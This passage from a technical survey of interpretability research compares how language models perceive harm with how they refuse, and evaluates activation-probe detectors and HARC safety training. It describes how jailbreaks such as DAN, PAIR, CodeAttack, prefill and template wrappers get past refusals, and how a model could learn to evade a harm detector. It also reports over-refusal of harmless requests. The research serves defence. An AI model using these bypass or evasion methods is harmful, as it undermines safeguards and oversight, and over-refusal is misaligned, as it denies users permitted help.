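Every model refused less when it was shown the tools, even though the instructions still asked for prose. Telling a model that it was an autonomous assistant, without showing it any tools, had only small and inconsistent effects. Harm could still be decoded from the activations throughout, though a little less accurately.

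Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusal with tools and in conversation at equal harm readings, a comparison that steering can't replace. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. The reading at which a model refused half the time was higher with tools in every model, which means that θ in the rule had risen. In conversation, this point was below the readings of all harmful requests for five of the eight models, so those models refused nearly all such requests.

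Harm readings were also lower with tools than without for 81–100% of requests in the seven models that aren't mixtures of experts. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations moved about as far along random directions, so the shift wasn't specific to harm. A general shift could still lower perceived harm if later layers don't adjust for it, but it can't explain the higher threshold. If tools lower the reading without lowering perceived harm, then when two requests have equal readings, the model perceives the one with tools as more harmful, yet refuses it less often.

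A more serious problem is that they measured harm at the reply-start token in a late layer, where the harm and refusal directions nearly coincided, with cosines at 76–97% of the maximum that the noise in the data would allow. The harm reading may therefore partly measure refusal. If so, the result would still show that the last steps towards a refusal differ when tools are available, but not that the model perceives the same harm.

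Some of the gap may also come from over-refusal in conversation rather than greater permissiveness with tools. Without tools, the models refused roughly 23–61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests, even excluding replies that only mentioned the lack of tools.

The representation of harm also changed when tools were present. The harm directions with and without tools had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71, whereas directions from separate halves of the requests in one setting had cosines of at least 0.94. In the same seven models, ablating the neurons most specific to one setting reduced that setting's harm reading more than ablating the neurons most specific to the other setting. Later layers that respond mainly to the conversational direction might therefore pick up less of the harm signal when tools are present, even though a probe can still recover it.

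### After fine-tuning

Training can also reduce refusal without much change in harm perception. Zhao and colleagues examined models that accepted harmful requests after further fine-tuning. The models complied with harmful requests that weren't part of that training, but their harm scores at the request-end token were almost unchanged.

This result could reflect either a clear failure to convert harm perception into refusal or a confounded score. Fine-tuning doesn't alter the wording of the test requests, so a score that mostly reflected their style or final token would also stay the same. However, at the reply-start token, activations for the newly accepted harmful requests still differed from those for accepted harmless ones, and adding this difference to the activations for other harmless requests made the models refuse many of them. Confounding is a weaker explanation for this effect,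 because there is no obvious reason a difference in style would cause refusals. The effect weakened only slightly with more fine-tuning, so the training had apparently left most of the later steps that lead to refusal intact while making the models less likely to use them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request sometimes weakens its refusal of others. Refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm, so changing one may affect them all. The researchers tested only a narrow form of fine-tuning, and broader training might well change the model's perception of harm too.

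### The dispute over adversarial prompts

Researchers disagree most about adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that successful jailbreaks suppress the harm signal, but Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal often stays intact while the refusal signal falls.

Ball and colleagues studied seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful questions and 26 kinds of adversarial prompt. They computed a harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared most of their words and structure. In most models, activations for successful adversarial prompts had a lower cosine similarity with this direction than activations for the plain questions. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But the kinds of prompt that lowered the similarity most weren't the most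 successful, and some very successful kinds lowered it only a little. Ball and colleagues therefore allow that a model may sometimes recognise the harm and still fail to refuse.

Under most of the adversarial prompts Zhao and colleagues tested, the refusal score at the reply-start token generally became negative, while the harm score at the request-end token stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewording was the exception and sometimes made the harm score negative too. Lower perceived harm is less surprising there because rewording changes the request itself.

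Token position could explain part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues measured the signal at what they call the last instruction token, which could mean the request-end token or a template token after it. Zhao and colleagues list the study among those that used the reply-start token. If they are right, the drop is almost inevitable, because activations there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, and an adversarial prompt counts as successful only if the model doesn't refuse. The signal would then fall even if perceived harm stayed the same.

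Tokens at the end of the prompt can encode refusal, so Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a harm direction averaged over all tokens. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as expected if the original reading included a refusal signal. However, averaging also brings in many tokens that carry little information about harm, which could itself weaken the measurement.

Adversarial text often surrounds or follows the request, so the request-end token, the last token of the user's message, may belong to that text. A harm score that stays high at this token under an adversarial prompt could therefore reflect how the prompt ends, as it did in most of the small models that Chang and colleagues examined.

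The two studies also use different measures, which can disagree about the same activation. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, where the first represents harm, the second represents what is common to all prompts, and the third represents unrelated content. Suppose also that the centres for harmful and harmless requests are (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0).

| Prompt | Activation | Cosine with harm direction | Score of Zhao and colleagues |
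|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (3, 4, 0) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Same request with unrelated text | (3, 4, 6) | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The harm component is 3 in both rows. The cosine falls by more than a third because the activation is longer, though the drop looks like suppression. The score in the last column also falls but stays positive, so the request remains on the harmful side. The signal can be both lower than for the plain request, which one study tests, and still closer to harm than to harmlessness, which the other tests.

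Models probably fail to refuse in both ways, sometimes with their perception of harm intact and sometimes with it weakened. The evidence for intact perception is stronger when the wording of the request itself stays the same, and the evidence for weakened perception is stronger when it changes. Reporting both the projection and the cosine, at both token positions in the same model, would show how much real disagreement remains.

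### What "the model knew" can mean

When a probe detects harm in a request that the model went on to answer, it shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. This isn't enough to conclude that the model knew the request was harmful. A classifier that only counts words could probably also tell AdvBench from Alpaca, without knowing what harm is.

A researcher with a probe may also have information that the model lacks. Aziz and colleagues found that thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked badly in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language often improved the thresholds by showing where the harmful range begins. A model that receives a request in Khmer has no such labels, so some of the harm information it seems to ignore may be usable only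 by someone who can reset the threshold.

The phrase can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Meaning of "the model knew" | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations contained the information | A probe separates harmful from harmless requests | Whether any later layer uses the difference |
| It could use the information | It says that the request could cause harm when asked, and ablating the harm direction changes that answer | Whether it uses the information without being asked |
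| The information affected its reply, but not enough to cause a refusal | Ablating the harm direction makes a refusal even less likely | What outweighed the harm signal |

Most of the evidence on languages, tools and fine-tuning supports only the claim in the first row. Steering also shows that later layers can respond to more of the signal, but not that they respond to the amount already there. The ablations by Aziz and colleagues show that a model uses the direction, but they ran them on high-resource prompts, which the models usually refuse. Swapping content between matched requests, as in the interchange experiment on OLMo-3, would be a better test for requests that models don't refuse, because it uses naturally occurring amounts of the signal.

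Even the claim in the last row doesn't imply that the model considered the harm and decided to disregard it, because a signal too weak to reach a threshold would produce the same evidence.

The distinction also affects what could fix the failure. If a model already responds to the harm signal, as Gemma 2 9B seems to in low-resource languages, strengthening the signal or lowering the threshold may be enough. Neither is likely to help much with the Amharic prompts that Qwen2.5 7B still didn't refuse after Aziz and colleagues strengthened the signal. For those, the model may first have to learn what the request means or how to connect its internal representations to a refusal.

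## Using harm perception to detect harm and to train models

If a model's activations signal harm in requests that it goes on to answer, developers could use that signal to flag harmful requests during normal use, or train the model so that the signal leads to refusal more reliably. Detectors that use the signal work well on requests that resemble their training examples but are much less accurate when the requests are reworded. Training the model this way has greatly reduced the success of several kinds of jailbreak, although the two largest models tested also refused more harmless requests afterwards.

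### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from their clustering score, an activation's cosine with the harmful centre minus its cosine with the harmless one. Latent Guard averages this score at the request-end token over all layers and flags the request as harmful if the result is positive. The centres need only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. In an invented model with four layers, a request might give these values:

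| Layer | Cosine with harmful centre | Cosine with harmless centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The average difference is 0.04, so Latent Guard flags the request even though the first layer points the other way.

Latent Guard needs much less compute than the usual alternative, a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard uses activations that the chat model computes anyway, and its result is ready before the reply begins. It should also keep working after narrow fine-tuning, which barely changed the harm scores of harmful requests.

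### Comparison with Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. The table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second, in per cent.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, followed by an optimised string of tokens | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
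| Harmful, persuasively reworded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with its clearest lead on persuasive prompts. Its worst loss was on template prompts in Qwen2, where it missed almost half of them.

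The last two rows favour Latent Guard somewhat because their test requests came from XSTest and SORRY-Bench. Latent Guard's harmless examples also included prompts from XSTest, and its harmful ones could include requests from SORRY-Bench.

Latent Guard did worse on data from other sources. In ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of unsafe prompts and passed 92.6% of safe ones. Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 34.0% and passed 80.1%. With Llama 2, it caught 72.7% of unsafe prompts but passed only 35.3% of safe ones.

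The gaps were even larger on a moderation set from OpenAI. Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 21.5% of the sexual content, against 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a few examples from the same set, including 50 of sexual content, raised Latent Guard's figure to 94.1%. The reported results cover only unsafe text, so the added examples may simply have moved the harmful centre towards the style of that set. Testing harmless text from the same source would show whether this happened.

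Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, so beating it doesn't show that Latent Guard would beat current guard models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with 12.6 million parameters, as competitive with guard models more than 1,000 times larger. The size comparison applies only if Llama 3.1 8B is running anyway, since the probes need its activations. The probes' F1 scores were 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It also depends on the proportion of test prompts that are harmful, so it doesn't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

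### Detection at an equal false-alarm rate

A detector can catch more harmful requests just by flagging more requests overall. So in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared detectors with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. If a model refused 10 of 200 harmless prompts, they set the detector's threshold so that it also flagged exactly 10 of them, then counted the harmful prompts it caught.

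They tested 15 chat models on reworded harmful and harmless requests, some in a persuasive style and others in jailbreak-style wrappers. At the request-end token, Latent Guard ranked the prompts by harm less accurately than a TF-IDF classifier in every model. The TF-IDF classifier uses only the words and two-word phrases in a prompt, giving more weight to rarer ones. More flexible probes on the activations did about as well as classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. The chat models' activations at this token therefore offered no clear advantage over the text itself.

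Detectors at the reply-start token caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the models' own refusals. To see where such a gain comes from, suppose there are 100 harmful prompts and the detector catches 27 of the 32 that the model refused and 17 of the 68 that it answered:

gain = 17 caught among the answered − 5 missed among the refused = 12

The 12-point gain depends entirely on the prompts counted as answered. Mishra and colleagues found that some of the replies to these prompts refused or hedged in words that were not on their list of refusal phrases, so part of the gain is an advantage over phrase matching rather than over the model's behaviour.

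They also examined whether a detector's score reflects harm or the model's plan to refuse:

score = a × judgement of the request + b × plan to refuse + noise

A detector with a large b is a poor safeguard, because a jailbreak that weakens the plan to refuse also lowers the score. To look for this, they took prompts that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. Let π(A) be the probability that A's detector scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and π(B) the same for B. Their statistic is

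Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both detectors gave each prompt the same score, a π(A) of 0.7 would mean a π(B) of 0.3, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decisions. Π was 0.45 to 0.49 when the score was the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, which is a direct estimate of the refusal decision.

In this and related tests, scores at the request-end token were largely independent of the model's decision, while scores at the reply-start token varied with it. This supports the positional difference that Zhao and colleagues reported, and the tests cover many more models. But the request-end scores might reflect only the request's wording, which would also make them independent of the decision. The TF-IDF result makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

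The two studies don't directly contradict each other on persuasive prompts, where Zhao and colleagues found a large advantage. Their test counted how many successful harmful prompts Latent Guard flagged but included no harmless prompts in the same persuasive style, so a detector that responded partly to the style would do well.

### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless requests that it lets through. Suppose four harmful requests score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four harmless ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 flags two harmful requests and no harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.25 flags a third harmful request, but also two harmless ones. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a detector that more often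 scores harmful requests above harmless ones.

Kwon had this problem with a harm probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The probe, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97 but harmful XSTest requests only 0.49. Kwon then added MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, to the training data to make the probe less dependent on AdvBench's phrasing.

| Training data | Average score, harmful XSTest | Average score, harmless XSTest | Harmless XSTest flagged | AUC |
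|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench only | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

Both average scores rose by 0.40 while the AUC barely changed. The broader data made the probe more likely to classify any request as harmful, much as a lower threshold would have, but did not make it better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

A developer could set a separate threshold for each source of requests, but that takes labelled examples from each source. Even then the AUC would stay at about 0.79, so the harmless prompt would score higher than the harmful one in roughly one random pair in five. The AUC can be lower still when each harmful prompt is matched with a harmless one on the same topic. In a study that Mishra and colleagues cite, it fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 for activation probes tested this way.

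### Attacks before and after the measured token

A probe on the prompt has one reliable advantage, which is that prefill attacks can't change its result. These attacks force the reply to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". The forced words come after the prompt, so they can't affect the prompt's activations. In Kwon's test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, but the probe still flagged every harmful request and none of the ordinary Alpaca ones. Kwon notes that this is just the probe's normal accuracy on easy prompts. Prefill doesn't affect guard models that classify the prompt either, for the same reason.

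Attacks that rewrite the prompt can change the activation a probe reads. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the prompt's last token in three models and tested them on SORRY-Bench requests, first alone and then inside jailbreak templates.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
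| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A larger probe didn't reliably help. Increasing its internal width from 64 to 1,024 raised detection of template prompts to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo-3.

Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In every missed prompt where the original request could be located, the probe fired at the request. This suggests that evidence of harm is present but that the probe no longer detects it at the last token. However, the probes also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems. A detector that flagged a prompt whenever any token scored highly would flag all of those harmless prompts too.

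Doda's alternative looks at how activations change over the whole request. It fits one statistical model to sequences of activations from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then asks which makes a new sequence more likely:

score = (log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)) / number of tokens

This method flagged 97–98% of the template prompts and only 6–15% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But all the template prompts contained harmful requests, so the method might be detecting the templates rather than the harm. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would test that. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

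### Training with HARC

Chua and colleagues instead use the signal for training. Their method, HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), aims to make a model refuse whenever it detects harm in the request or in its own reply.

They included the reply because of how three attacks affected Llama 3.1 8B. A role-play attack called DAN left the harm reading high but lowered the refusal reading. PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered the harm reading, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, left both readings low. Once the model was writing harmful replies to the DAN and PAIR prompts, both readings were high. For CodeAttack, the harm reading rose only moderately, so training on the reply has a weaker harm signal to use.

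HARC first measures two cosines:

p(harm) = cos(activation at the request-end token, harm direction)

p(refusal) = cos(activation at a later template token, refusal direction)

It then adds a penalty, which training tries to reduce:

harmful prompt: penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(refusal))

harmless prompt: penalty = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal))

For example, a harmful prompt with p(harm) = 0.4 and p(refusal) = −0.1 has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, mostly because of its low refusal cosine. The penalty is zero when both cosines are at least 0.5.

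A second penalty has the same form, but uses the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply and two directions computed from replies. The full objective is

total = prompt penalty + reply penalty + 10 × change penalty + refusal penalty

The change penalty measures how much the model's next-token probabilities on harmless conversations differ from the original model's. It has the largest weight because Chua and colleagues consider general ability the easiest thing to damage. The refusal penalty falls as the model assigns more probability to the words of a refusal after a harmful request.

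Training updates a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total in Llama 3.1 8B. It applies the two cosine penalties in up to four layers where the harm and refusal directions are most distinct. Because the activations shift as the model learns, training recomputes the directions every 200 steps and mixes 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one.

No term in the objective makes refusal depend on perceived harm, despite the method's name. The objective penalizes the two cosines separately, and the training labels determine which way each should move. A model could therefore meet both targets by learning two independent responses to the same harmful prompts. Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect.

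### Gains and costs

Chua and colleagues used four attacks on JailbreakBench requests to test HARC, including on the two largest models. The attack score in the table is a judge's average rating of the replies, rescaled so that 0 means a clear refusal and 1 means full compliance. A score of 0.092 therefore doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks succeeded. CoCoNot is a second test of over-refusal, and general ability is an average over five standard tests.

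| Model | Attack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

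HARC made the two smaller models much more resistant to attack, with almost no side effects. Other methods often increased over-refusal along with robustness. RepBend, which also reshapes activations, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's attack score to 0.078, but the model then refused 87.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. HARC had side effects in the larger models too. Chua and colleagues describe these models' over-refusal as close to the original level, but Qwen2.5 72B refused more than five times as many CoCoNot prompts as before.

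The cosine penalties add robustness beyond ordinary refusal training. On three of the attacks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with only the refusal and change penalties and 0.120 with all four. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score fell from 0.400 to 0.173. The reply penalty added no robustness on average, since leaving it out gave 0.120 in Llama and 0.147 in Qwen. Its main benefit was to lower Qwen's XSTest refusal rate from 5.7% to 2.6%. None of these runs replaced the harm and refusal directions with arbitrary ones, so pushing harmful and harmless prompts apart along other directions might work as well.

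CodeAttack remained the most successful attack, and its score in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues argue that its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions, so the penalty has almost nothing to amplify. The formula doesn't support this, because the gradient of a cosine p with respect to an activation x has length √(1 − p²) / ‖x‖, which is greatest at a right angle. A more likely reason is that requests hidden in code are too unlike the harmful requests used in training for the training to generalize to them.

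HARC is also easy to undo for anyone who can change the weights. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama 3.1 8B to its original behaviour. Circuit Breakers, a method that changes the activations more broadly, took about 400 to undo. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know which directions HARC uses.

### Reading a signal after training on it

HARC rewards a high harm reading on harmful requests, so it could make a detector more accurate on requests like those in its training data. It could also make the detector less useful for catching the model's own mistakes. In Mishra and colleagues' formula, bringing harm and refusal together would increase b, the part of the score that follows the plan to refuse.

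Chua and colleagues measured changes consistent with this. The harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. Readings from harmful replies fell along a single line, with harm and refusal rising together. CodeAttack prompts still had low readings on both, so a detector based on the harm direction would probably miss the same prompts that the model fails to refuse. Chua and colleagues didn't test a detector on the trained models, so this is an inference from the readings.

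Training that rewards a low harm reading would be more of a concern, because a model penalised whenever a detector fires might learn to keep the reading low while still giving harmful answers. HARC doesn't train models this way, and Mishra and colleagues don't study activations optimised to evade a detector. Their disagreement statistic, Π, could still help with models trained by HARC. If Π at the request-end token rose after training, the harm reading would have begun to follow the model's own refusals.
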